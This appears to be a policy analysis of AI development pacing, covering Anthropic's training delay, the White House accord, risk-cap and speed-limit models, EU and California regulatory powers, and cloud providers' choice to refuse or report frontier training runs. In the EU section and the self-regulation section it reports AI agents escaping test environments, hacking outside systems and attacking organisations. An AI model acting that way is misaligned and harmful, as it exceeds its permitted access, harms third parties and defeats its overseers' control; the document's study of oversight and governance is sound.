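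Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay. According to Parekh, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and will not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could withdraw them more easily than its old promise to pause.

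Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's baseline, if one of three racing labs finished takeoff six weeks later, the risk would fall from 75 to about 74 percent, and that lab's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. If all three labs finished six weeks later, the risk would fall to 72 percent and no lab's chance of winning would change. These figures don't include better security or the work of the transferred staff, which may be worth more than the delay.

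The delay shows that a leading lab can slow down a little without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not consider a six-week delay ruinous.

### Whether leading the race makes rivals safer

The sequel also contains an actor analysis of Anthropic. Amodei argues that a company that builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially can make the total risk lower than if it did not exist. He says other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a race to the top. As evidence, he says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices.

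Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals respond to Anthropic's safety practices and calls this a "cool dynamic", but he objects that they respond to its speed too. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

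This is a strong objection, because Amodei's evidence covers only one of the strategy's two effects. Recruits' remarks may show that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, but not how much faster those rivals develop AI because Anthropic is at the frontier. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field and says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension. To justify the strategy, an actor analysis would have to estimate both effects.

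Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small. He thinks good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to regulate frontier AI, and that liability is vital but not enough alone.

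The AI Futures Project disagrees on a related point. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls Part 2 a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. In August, some of the group's members had been unsure whether aggressive pacing should start yet.

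Whose agreement is necessary therefore depends on how much time safety research needs. If one extra year is enough, the American government might be able to provide it alone, since the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up. If the research needs many years, China has to take part. The upper end of Amodei's "year or two" is longer than the lead he describes, which is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so his plan relies on better security and tighter export controls to slow China down too.

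Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is much easier to endorse pacing than to defend any of the flawed ways of doing it, so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. He expects governments to attempt some kind of pacing before long, and to pick a bad version if nobody has worked out a better one. The proposed compute shares and waiting periods are at least specific enough for officials to criticise.

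### The White House accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with representatives of six companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

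- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or hack other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

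The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the accord was only a start. Neither a whole-world model nor an analysis for a single decision maker is known to have informed the accord.

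Self-regulation has advantages because labs know their own systems better than officials do and can change their controls without waiting for Congress. But it works worst where a company's interests differ from the public's. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is an equally good argument for having outside auditors and board committees and for making them compulsory.

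In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much compute to put into capability research and still gains as much from arriving early. The audits could reduce the danger by making labs do more or better safety work, though faster racing would cancel part of the gain. Passing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change any of this.

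Gan's model does not cover how well the controls and audits would work, so the finding concerns only speed. An audit that stopped one dangerous AI model from escaping could be worth far more than Gan's model can show. The administration has not promised to slow anyone down, so the finding does not refute its case, but it does mean that people who want a slower race need a different measure.

If the labs used the promised meetings to agree to develop products more slowly, they would risk breaking antitrust law. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Justice Department guidance calls for judging qualifying joint work on standards case by case, by its effects on competition, rather than banning it automatically. Gan suggests treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that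 an exemption would be harmless. The labs could therefore carry out Amodei's democratic coordination with much less legal risk if a law permitted it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedding evaluators is the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them, and he reads the accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. According to the AI Futures Project, METR already had employee-level access at Anthropic by early August, and many companies have begun sharing information with METR about their risks. However, the group notes that a risk report by METR contains no numerical estimates, which a monthly risk cap would need.

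Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could help rivals learn sooner when a lab starts racing. That works only if the evaluator's agreement with the lab covers the speed of capability research as well as safety practices, and if rivals receive the findings in time. A rival might tolerate a redacted description of a training method, but a publication delay of several months could hide the kind of lead that makes pacing fail.

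A lab that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also choose them and negotiate the terms, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to avoid conflict with the lab. Amodei compares the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but they have legal authority, and a bank cannot send them away. A law could give AI evaluators the same independence, which is probably the best reason for including evaluators among the five principles.

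### Who can do what

Federal action on testing and on China is harder to judge. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a few days after the accord, The Star's headline was *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

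Congress may become more active after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. The table shows how far each measure had come by early December 2026. Where the table mentions Congress, the law would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

| Measure | Who can carry it out alone | Whose agreement it needs | Status in December 2026 |
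|---|---|---|---|
| Developing tools for pacing | The American government or any lab can begin | Other governments, for an international effort | Employees asked for it in July; no international programme is known |
| Evaluators inside a lab | Any lab, with a willing evaluator | Congress, to oblige every lab | Under way at Anthropic; a law that obliges every lab is a proposal |
| The accord's controls and audits | Any lab | Congress, to make them binding | Six companies have signed, with no penalties |
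| Delaying one lab's next model | Any lab | Nobody's | Anthropic has delayed training until at least January |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Any lab, for its own models | Congress, for a wait of 60 to 90 days at every lab | Anthropic is trying 14 days; the law is a proposal |
| Tests that can block training or release | No outside tester has this power over every lab | Congress | A proposal; the existing federal framework is voluntary |
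| Minimum compute shares, or a nine-month lag | Any lab, for itself | The federal government and possibly Congress, for a common rule | Proposals |
| A monthly risk cap | Nobody yet | The federal government, independent assessors and possibly Congress | A proposal, with no accepted way to measure the risk |
| A pause by all American labs | The federal government, in the AI Futures Project's view | Possibly Congress | A proposal, which Amodei opposes |
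| An agreement between labs to limit speed | Nobody | The other labs, and the government because of antitrust law | The accord contains no such limit |
| An international slowdown | Nobody | The American and Chinese governments at least | No agreement; Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety |

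## A regulator's decision: limiting risk without knowing how well safety research works

Suppose the American government adopted the monthly risk cap that the AI Futures Project proposes. It would probably promise the public that the danger would stay below the cap and that American labs would not fall so far behind schedule that China overtook them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises. The regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Labs can meet a strict cap with little delay if the research is very productive, but the same cap could hold them up for years if it isn't.

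Gan uses the race model's takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three labs together, or about 1.6 percent each. The limit on delay is 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American labs stopped. This limit applies at every capability level, because a rival could overtake at any of them. A lab that falls 15 months behind breaks the limit even if it later catches up.

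Gan expresses safety productivity as a multiple of a fitted value. At that value, a month of research with the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The fitted value is also based on the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the productivity that would produce it.

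### The least time that safety research needs

If nobody had done any safety research, just operating the last model of the takeoff period would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

Labs can speed up safety research by giving it all their compute, which is 20 times the usual amount. Because returns diminish, they then learn only 2.74 times as fast. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. In general, the time T that the labs need satisfies

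T ≥ ln(h/c) / (0.236·a),

where h is the last model's hazard without safety research, c is the cap and a is productivity as a multiple of the fitted value. The constant 0.236 is the most that a month of research can take off the logarithm of the hazard when a is 1.

The labs have 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. They can meet the cap in that time only if a is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. At half the fitted productivity they would need 34 months, and no pause or change in the order of research would let them meet the cap in time. The true minimum is higher than 0.57, because that figure assumes the labs give all their compute to safety research for 30 months, which would leave none for building the last model.

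Stricter promises raise the threshold. By the same formula, halving the cap requires one more halving of the hazard and raises the threshold to 0.67. Allowing six months of delay instead of 12 raises it to 0.72. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, all hazards would be about a fifth as large, and the threshold for the same cap would fall to 0.35. Gan instead tightens the cap in proportion when the risk is lower, which leaves the threshold at 0.57. A regulator could loosen either promise to make the pair easier to keep, but it would still have to know roughly how productive safety research is.

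### Safety research first, then development

Gan also constructs a policy that comes close to the theoretical limit. For the first 12 months, the labs put all their compute into safety research and develop nothing. They then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Their compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so each stage takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the other seven eighths stay in safety research.

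This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. This threshold is higher than the simple calculation's 0.57 mainly because that calculation leaves out step hazard, which doubles the last model's hazard in this scenario and so requires one more halving. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy can keep both promises.

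At the fitted value for the productivity of safety research, the policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. If productivity is 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk, while the risk at full speed is above 75 percent. These are very large reductions for a year's delay, and they come from the amount of safety research rather than the delay itself.

Customers bear much of the loss. They receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the services they would have had in the first two years and 13 percent of those in the first five. The five-year figure is lower because compute and model quality keep growing, which makes five years of services at full speed worth almost 14 times as much as two in Gan's measure. Gan does not adjust these values for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services, so the comparison overstates what customers give up for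 safety.

Better evidence would let the regulator limit risk with a smaller loss of services. If it could rule out safety productivity below the fitted value, the labs could spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then give customers 39 percent of their compute. Five-year services would fall by 4.1 percent, though the remaining risk would be 8 percent rather than 2. A government considering a cap therefore has a good reason to fund measurements of safety productivity first.

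Two assumptions make the policy look easier than it would be. The first is that labs keep doubling their compute every six months while they sell nothing, although investors might well stop paying for chips. If compute stood still during the first year and then grew as usual, the required productivity would rise from 0.69 to 0.78 by Gan's formulas. The second, more important assumption is that lessons from early models apply fully to later ones. If half of the knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period, the policy requires a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the fitted value.

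The speed of takeoff affects the guarantee less than it affects how much service customers lose. With a 36-month takeoff period, the policy works at a productivity of 0.59, but customers lose 43 percent of services over five years because they wait 48 months for any.

### A monthly cap does not limit the total risk by much

A regulator could keep the hazard within the cap every month and still allow a high total risk of catastrophe. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy does far better only because its hazard stays well below the cap most of the time. A budget for the total hazard over the whole period would limit the risk directly, though the labs would still need time to do the safety research.

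The cap can increase the total risk if safety research is weak and labs slow down just enough to comply. They fall 25 months behind if safety research has half its fitted productivity, and 52 months behind if it has a quarter. At a quarter, they spend so long under a moderate hazard that the total risk rises by 20 percentage points. This increase assumes that full speed carries a 75 percent risk however productive safety research is. If weak research makes full speed more dangerous too, the cap can reduce the risk. At half the fitted productivity, the cap raises the risk by 6.6 points if the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, and lowers it by 5.4 points if weak research raises the full-speed risk.

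Rules that fix how labs divide their compute determine when each capability level arrives but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a cap limits the hazard but leaves the delay uncertain. The choice is similar to the one in pollution control between a tax, which fixes the price of emissions, and a limit, which fixes the quantity.

Gan compares these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger, adjusting each rule to cause a year's delay. Minimum compute shares for safety and customers lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause in which labs continue safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of the cap ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction, and that of making labs use older models for their research from a 12-point increase to a 36-point reduction. The most robust advice is therefore to move compute into safety research early, which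 fails only if that research is nearly useless. If the research produces nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points, because slowing down then only adds state hazard.

An early start is usually best for a single pause too. If labs stop development for the first 12 months, give the freed compute to safety research and then follow the full-speed path, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting until month 9 is better if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

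A cap can force a regulator to pause later than it would like. Suppose the cap is 0.15 a month, three times as high as Gan's main one, and both of those conditions hold. A 12-month pause then meets the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the labs learn too little to make the final models safe enough, and if it starts later, they have already broken the cap. Under Gan's main cap, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

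### What a regulator would have to see

Gan's regulator can observe whatever a rule requires. The second column of the table lists what Gan says this includes, and the third compares that list with what regulators can see in December 2026.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | What it can see now |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | How labs classify their compute, and the safety research they publish | The published research, but not the shares |
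| Pause with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Little; methods for checking exist mostly on paper |
| Pause with continued safety research | That capability research has stopped and that safety compute does safety research | Little, and much research serves both purposes |
| Lag before labs use a new model for research | Which model the researchers use | What labs disclose; evaluators inside a lab could check |
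| More compute for safety, taken from customers | How labs classify their compute, and the safety research they publish | The published research, but not the shares |
| Monthly cap | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it | Labs' own risk reports, with no accepted measure of hazard |

Chips and data centres are the easiest to observe because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect big concentrations of compute and distinguish training from serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. The cap is the only rule that limits danger directly, but it depends on the one quantity in the table that nobody knows how to measure. A regulator that had to start next month would do better with a lag or a pause, even though a cap would be better in principle.

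### When the lab knows more than the regulator

Gan's regulator is uncertain about safety research but knows how dangerous each capability level is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that may know less than the company it regulates. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the company can learn which by scaling it up or waiting. Scaling up is risky because it is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm.

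Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would itself scale up the technology by each date, using only its own information. It then forbids the company from going further, neither taxes nor rewards it for going more slowly, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result across everything the company might know and every degree of risk-taking the model allows.

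The proof starts with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator cannot improve on the path it would have chosen itself. A company with private information might go more slowly than the limit allows, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society is no worse off when it does. As an invented example, suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 2 if it is harmful, and the company would receive the whole gain but bear only half the loss. The step is worthwhile for society only if the chance of harm is below one third, but the company will take it whenever the chance is below one half. If the company holds back, the chance of harm must be at least one half, so holding back is also better for society.

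The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A tax that rose with speed, for example, might persuade a company to stop too early, and the regulator would then want to change the tax. A company that foresees such changes may alter its behaviour to influence them. Anthropic's promise to pause lacked the speed limit's protection against later change, and the company gave it up when keeping it no longer seemed worthwhile.

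This result strongly supports a particular form of rule but does not establish how strict the rule should be. The regulator has to solve a planner's problem to find the limit, and the guarantee does not protect against mistakes about how much harm the technology could do. The model has only one company, which always complies, and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their result supports revising limits as evidence changes, but Congress cannot use it to choose between a wait of 60 days and one of nine months.

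### The case for gradual adoption

A government might also limit where people use AI rather than how fast labs develop it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes.

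A sector should switch when the immediate gain in output is greater than

μ · λ · η · D.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and D is the total loss if it cannot. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Sectors that could do little damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones last.

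If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the last sector should switch after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, the last sector should switch after almost 60. The wait is longer for the better technology because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage, and a few years' delay matters little when the benefits keep growing for so long. By the paper's formula, only the more dangerous sectors should wait longer at the higher growth rate, while the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18.

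Companies in this model switch too early because they ignore part of the damage. The regulator can correct this with a tax in each sector equal to the expected harm that companies there ignore. A single tax for all sectors would delay everyone but could not change the order in which they switch. That matters if the most harmful uses are also very profitable, as AI-generated disinformation might be for a social media company. The regulator could instead temporarily ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors and leave the others free to use it.

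The advice to wait is not very robust. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans finds that if regulators learn mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because harms come to light sooner. Both kinds of learning probably occur with AI. Schools have to allow some chatbots to find out how they affect homework, but nobody should learn about an irreversible loss of control through real use.

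The three analyses give the regulator different knowledge and powers:

| | Gan | Koh and Sanguanmoo | Acemoglu and Lensman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator knows | How dangerous each capability level is without safety research | Its own evidence, and how much society would gain or lose | The probability of disaster and the damage in each sector |
| What it does not know | How productive safety research is | What else the company knows, and how much risk it wants to take | Whether a disaster is coming |
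| What it controls | How labs divide their compute | The highest permitted level of the technology at each date | Taxes or temporary bans in each sector |
| Foreign rivals | A fixed limit on delay | None | None |

All three are closer to planner models than to full actor analyses. In each, the regulator has limited information, but companies obey its rules and no rival responds. A real regulator also has to ask whether labs would hide research, move it abroad or challenge the rules in court.

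### The powers that regulators have

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some of the strongest powers over frontier AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

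The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

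The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The outcome matters beyond these two cases because much of the danger in Gan's model arises while labs are training and testing AI models, before releasing them for sale.

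The power to restrict sales is also a poor substitute for a limit on the speed of development. If the Commission took a model off the European market, its developer could still use the model for research, along with the compute that had served European customers. The lost revenue could slow development, but the freed compute might speed it up in the short run. The fine is also limited as a deterrent, because a lab that followed Gan's policy would sell nothing for 30 months, which would cost it far more than 3 percent of a year's turnover.

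California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The state cannot use the law to block a model or set a maximum risk. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

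These reports could still help a future regulator, because their summaries of the risks from internal use cover the stage at which European regulatory powers are most uncertain. But the labs choose their own methods and thresholds, so the state cannot simply add up the reported risks and compare the total with a cap.

Stronger powers were still only proposals in Congress in late 2026. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

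Requiring proof of imminent danger protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but could delay action until it is too late to help. In Gan's scenario, if development runs at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A pause that begins after about month 16 with the usual amount of safety research raises the total risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer. A court that waited for clear evidence might not act before then. The legal test has this weakness even if Gan's exact dates are wrong, provided that danger rises steeply towards the end.

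### What lawmakers relied on

The AI Act's recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, cite neither a planner model nor a race model. They draw mainly on other European laws and on principles such as those in the 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group. One recital lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among the possible dangers, but gives only "international approaches" as the source of these concerns. European recitals rarely cite academic research, so the missing citations are weak evidence about what officials had read.

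The European Commission's impact assessment, published with the original AI Act proposal in April 2021, compared several ways to regulate AI by their costs and their effects on safety and fundamental rights. It estimated that complying with the rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. It did not calculate the best speed of AI development or cover the rules for general-purpose models, which the European Parliament and national governments added later during negotiations.

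Most of these models did not exist in 2021. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* and the first version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper appeared in 2023, and Gan's and Bostrom's in 2026. Armstrong and colleagues had published their race model years earlier, but it was of little use for deciding which products needed a safety check. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the proposal for the AI Act and say that their results "provide a foundation" for stricter rules on riskier uses, but this doesn't show that policymakers used their model.

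SB 53 has a clearer link to the labs' own policies. In its findings, the California legislature states that major developers have already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting is inconsistent or insufficient. The law makes such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The legislature thus adopted a practice that Anthropic helped to start with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not adopt Anthropic's reasoning about when one lab should pause.

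The findings also refer to a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues largely from historical cases, such as what tobacco and oil companies knew about the harm their products did. It recommends transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which appear in SB 53 in some form. A state can take these measures without knowing the best speed of development or how rivals would respond.

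No federal bill of late 2026 is known to rely on a planner model or a race model either. The draft that Anthropic circulated shows a more direct kind of influence, where a lab writes the text itself. Lawmakers get the lab's technical knowledge, but the lab has an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. The draft is not law, so it does not yet count as uptake.

American lawmakers also have few occasions to cite such a model in a bill. Congress does not have to publish a cost-benefit analysis before it passes a law, but agencies usually prepare one for a major regulation, which is how the carbon price came into use. If Congress told an agency to set a waiting period or a monthly cap for AI, the agency would have to defend a specific number. It could use Gan's method to compare the options, but a court or a company opposed to the rule would soon ask where the agency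 got its figure for safety productivity.

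## A compute provider's decision: whom to serve and what to report

Gan's regulator can observe whatever its rules require, but a real regulator needs somebody to collect the information. When a lab rents its compute, the company that runs the data centre already holds much of that information and can cut off the lab's access. A cloud provider must therefore decide whether to serve a customer who asks for enough chips to train a frontier model, refuse, or tell the government.

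*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. An owner can keep people away from a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a data set can pass it on. Officials can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate several steps in chip production. These properties make a large training run relatively easy to find and stop, but they don't reveal whether it is dangerous.

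### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud companies know about their customers, based partly on the companies' privacy policies and on interviews with six providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
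| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the run would probably slow down |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Partly, but the run would probably slow down |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | The provider cannot see it anyway |

The number of chips and the hours of use give an upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer who rents 20,000 chips for 90 days has 43 million chip-hours, which could go to training one very large model, training dozens of small ones, or running a finished model for the public. To tell these apart, a provider can look at chip activity and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular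 patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet.

Software can do some of this sorting. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program identified, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model was running. But researchers had generated most of the test data themselves, and real customers' work varies more. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are frontier training runs, and the program misjudges 5 percent of the frontier runs and 5 percent of the other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so about five in six flags will be false. A provider can do better by checking only customers who rent enough chips for a frontier run, asking them what the chips are for, and comparing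 their answers with the data.

Even a correct flag shows only that somebody is training a large model. Unless the customer shares its code and data, the provider cannot see whether the customer has tested for dangerous capabilities or whether the training data include the genomes of viruses. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needed more technical work. A customer could also avoid being flagged by dividing its work among several providers, much as money launderers split a payment into amounts too small for a bank to report.

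On this basis they proposed that providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and restrict those who break the rules. Keeping records and closing accounts required no new technology. The usual security measures would stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. To shut off one dangerous model, providers had to either inspect the customer's code or data or close the whole account.

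### Refuse or report?

Suppose a provider has a tenth of the market, and a customer with a poor safety record asks it for the compute to do a very large training run. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the provider refuses, nine such customers in ten go to a competitor, so refusing removes 10 percent of the danger. The provider can instead accept the customer and report the run to a regulator whose orders bind every provider. If the regulator stops the run half the time, reporting removes 50 percent of the danger.

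The provider can also do both. The run then goes ahead only if the customer finds a competitor and the regulator fails to act, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. In general, if q is the chance that a refused customer goes elsewhere and r is the chance that the regulator stops a reported run, then refusing removes 1 − q of the danger, reporting removes r, and doing both removes

1 − q(1 − r).

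Reporting is therefore better than refusing whenever r is greater than 1 − q. The table assumes that a provider's market share equals the chance that a refused customer cannot find another provider.

| Market share | Refuse | Report, if the regulator acts 50% of the time | Do both | Report, if the regulator acts 5% of the time | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 55% | 5% | 14.5% |
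| 40% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 5% | 43% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 85% | 5% | 71.5% |

Only the dominant provider does more good by refusing than by reporting when the regulator is fairly reliable, but refusing is better at every market share in the table when the regulator is unreliable. Market share is only a rough guide to how much a refusal matters, however. A small provider's refusal matters a great deal if no other provider has 20,000 chips free that month.

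Refusing a customer can also do harm if the competitor that takes the customer has weaker security, because the run then becomes more dangerous. If nine in ten refused customers move, refusing increases the total danger when the move makes each run more than 11 percent more dangerous. The same threshold applies to a lab whose pause removes a tenth of the hazard, because nine-tenths of the original hazard remains in both cases.

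Once the provider has reported the run, also refusing it removes only another 5 percent of the danger. The provider loses the sale and may lose the chance to keep monitoring the customer. As a compromise, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider withhold the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. The provider can then keep a careful customer, and the regulator learns of the run before it starts.

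The percentages measure only the danger of the run, not its benefits. They are also reliable only if the provider has judged the customer correctly, and it knows little about the customer's safety work and nothing about that of labs it doesn't serve. If it wrongly turned away the most careful lab, it might help a reckless one take the lead. A regulator that hears from every provider can compare labs better, which is another reason to report.

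All of this depends on r. In December 2026, the federal government's power to stop a dangerous run by an American lab was still only proposed, so a report about such a lab might well achieve nothing. In that case, a provider with a tenth of the market would do more good by refusing to serve the lab, though refusing does little. The advice to report is robust only once a regulator has the power to act on reports.

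### When the lab is also the landlord, or the provider an investor

When a lab trains in its own data centres, there is no outside cloud provider that could refuse to serve it. Meta, for example, uses its compute mainly for itself, and Google is both a frontier lab and a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house compute, so that a company could not avoid them by being its own provider. But the lab would then be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need some other check, such as inspectors or electricity records. A chipmaker could refuse the lab's next order, but the lab could still use the chips it had already installed.

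Many cases lie in between. If a lab owns 70 percent of the chips it wants for a run and rents the rest, the provider's refusal delays the run but does not prevent it. A ten-week run would take a little over 14 weeks, assuming the work slows in proportion.

Providers also have financial ties to the labs they serve. By 2024, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and formed a partnership with it, and Amazon and Google had each done the same with Anthropic. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were looking into relationships of this kind.

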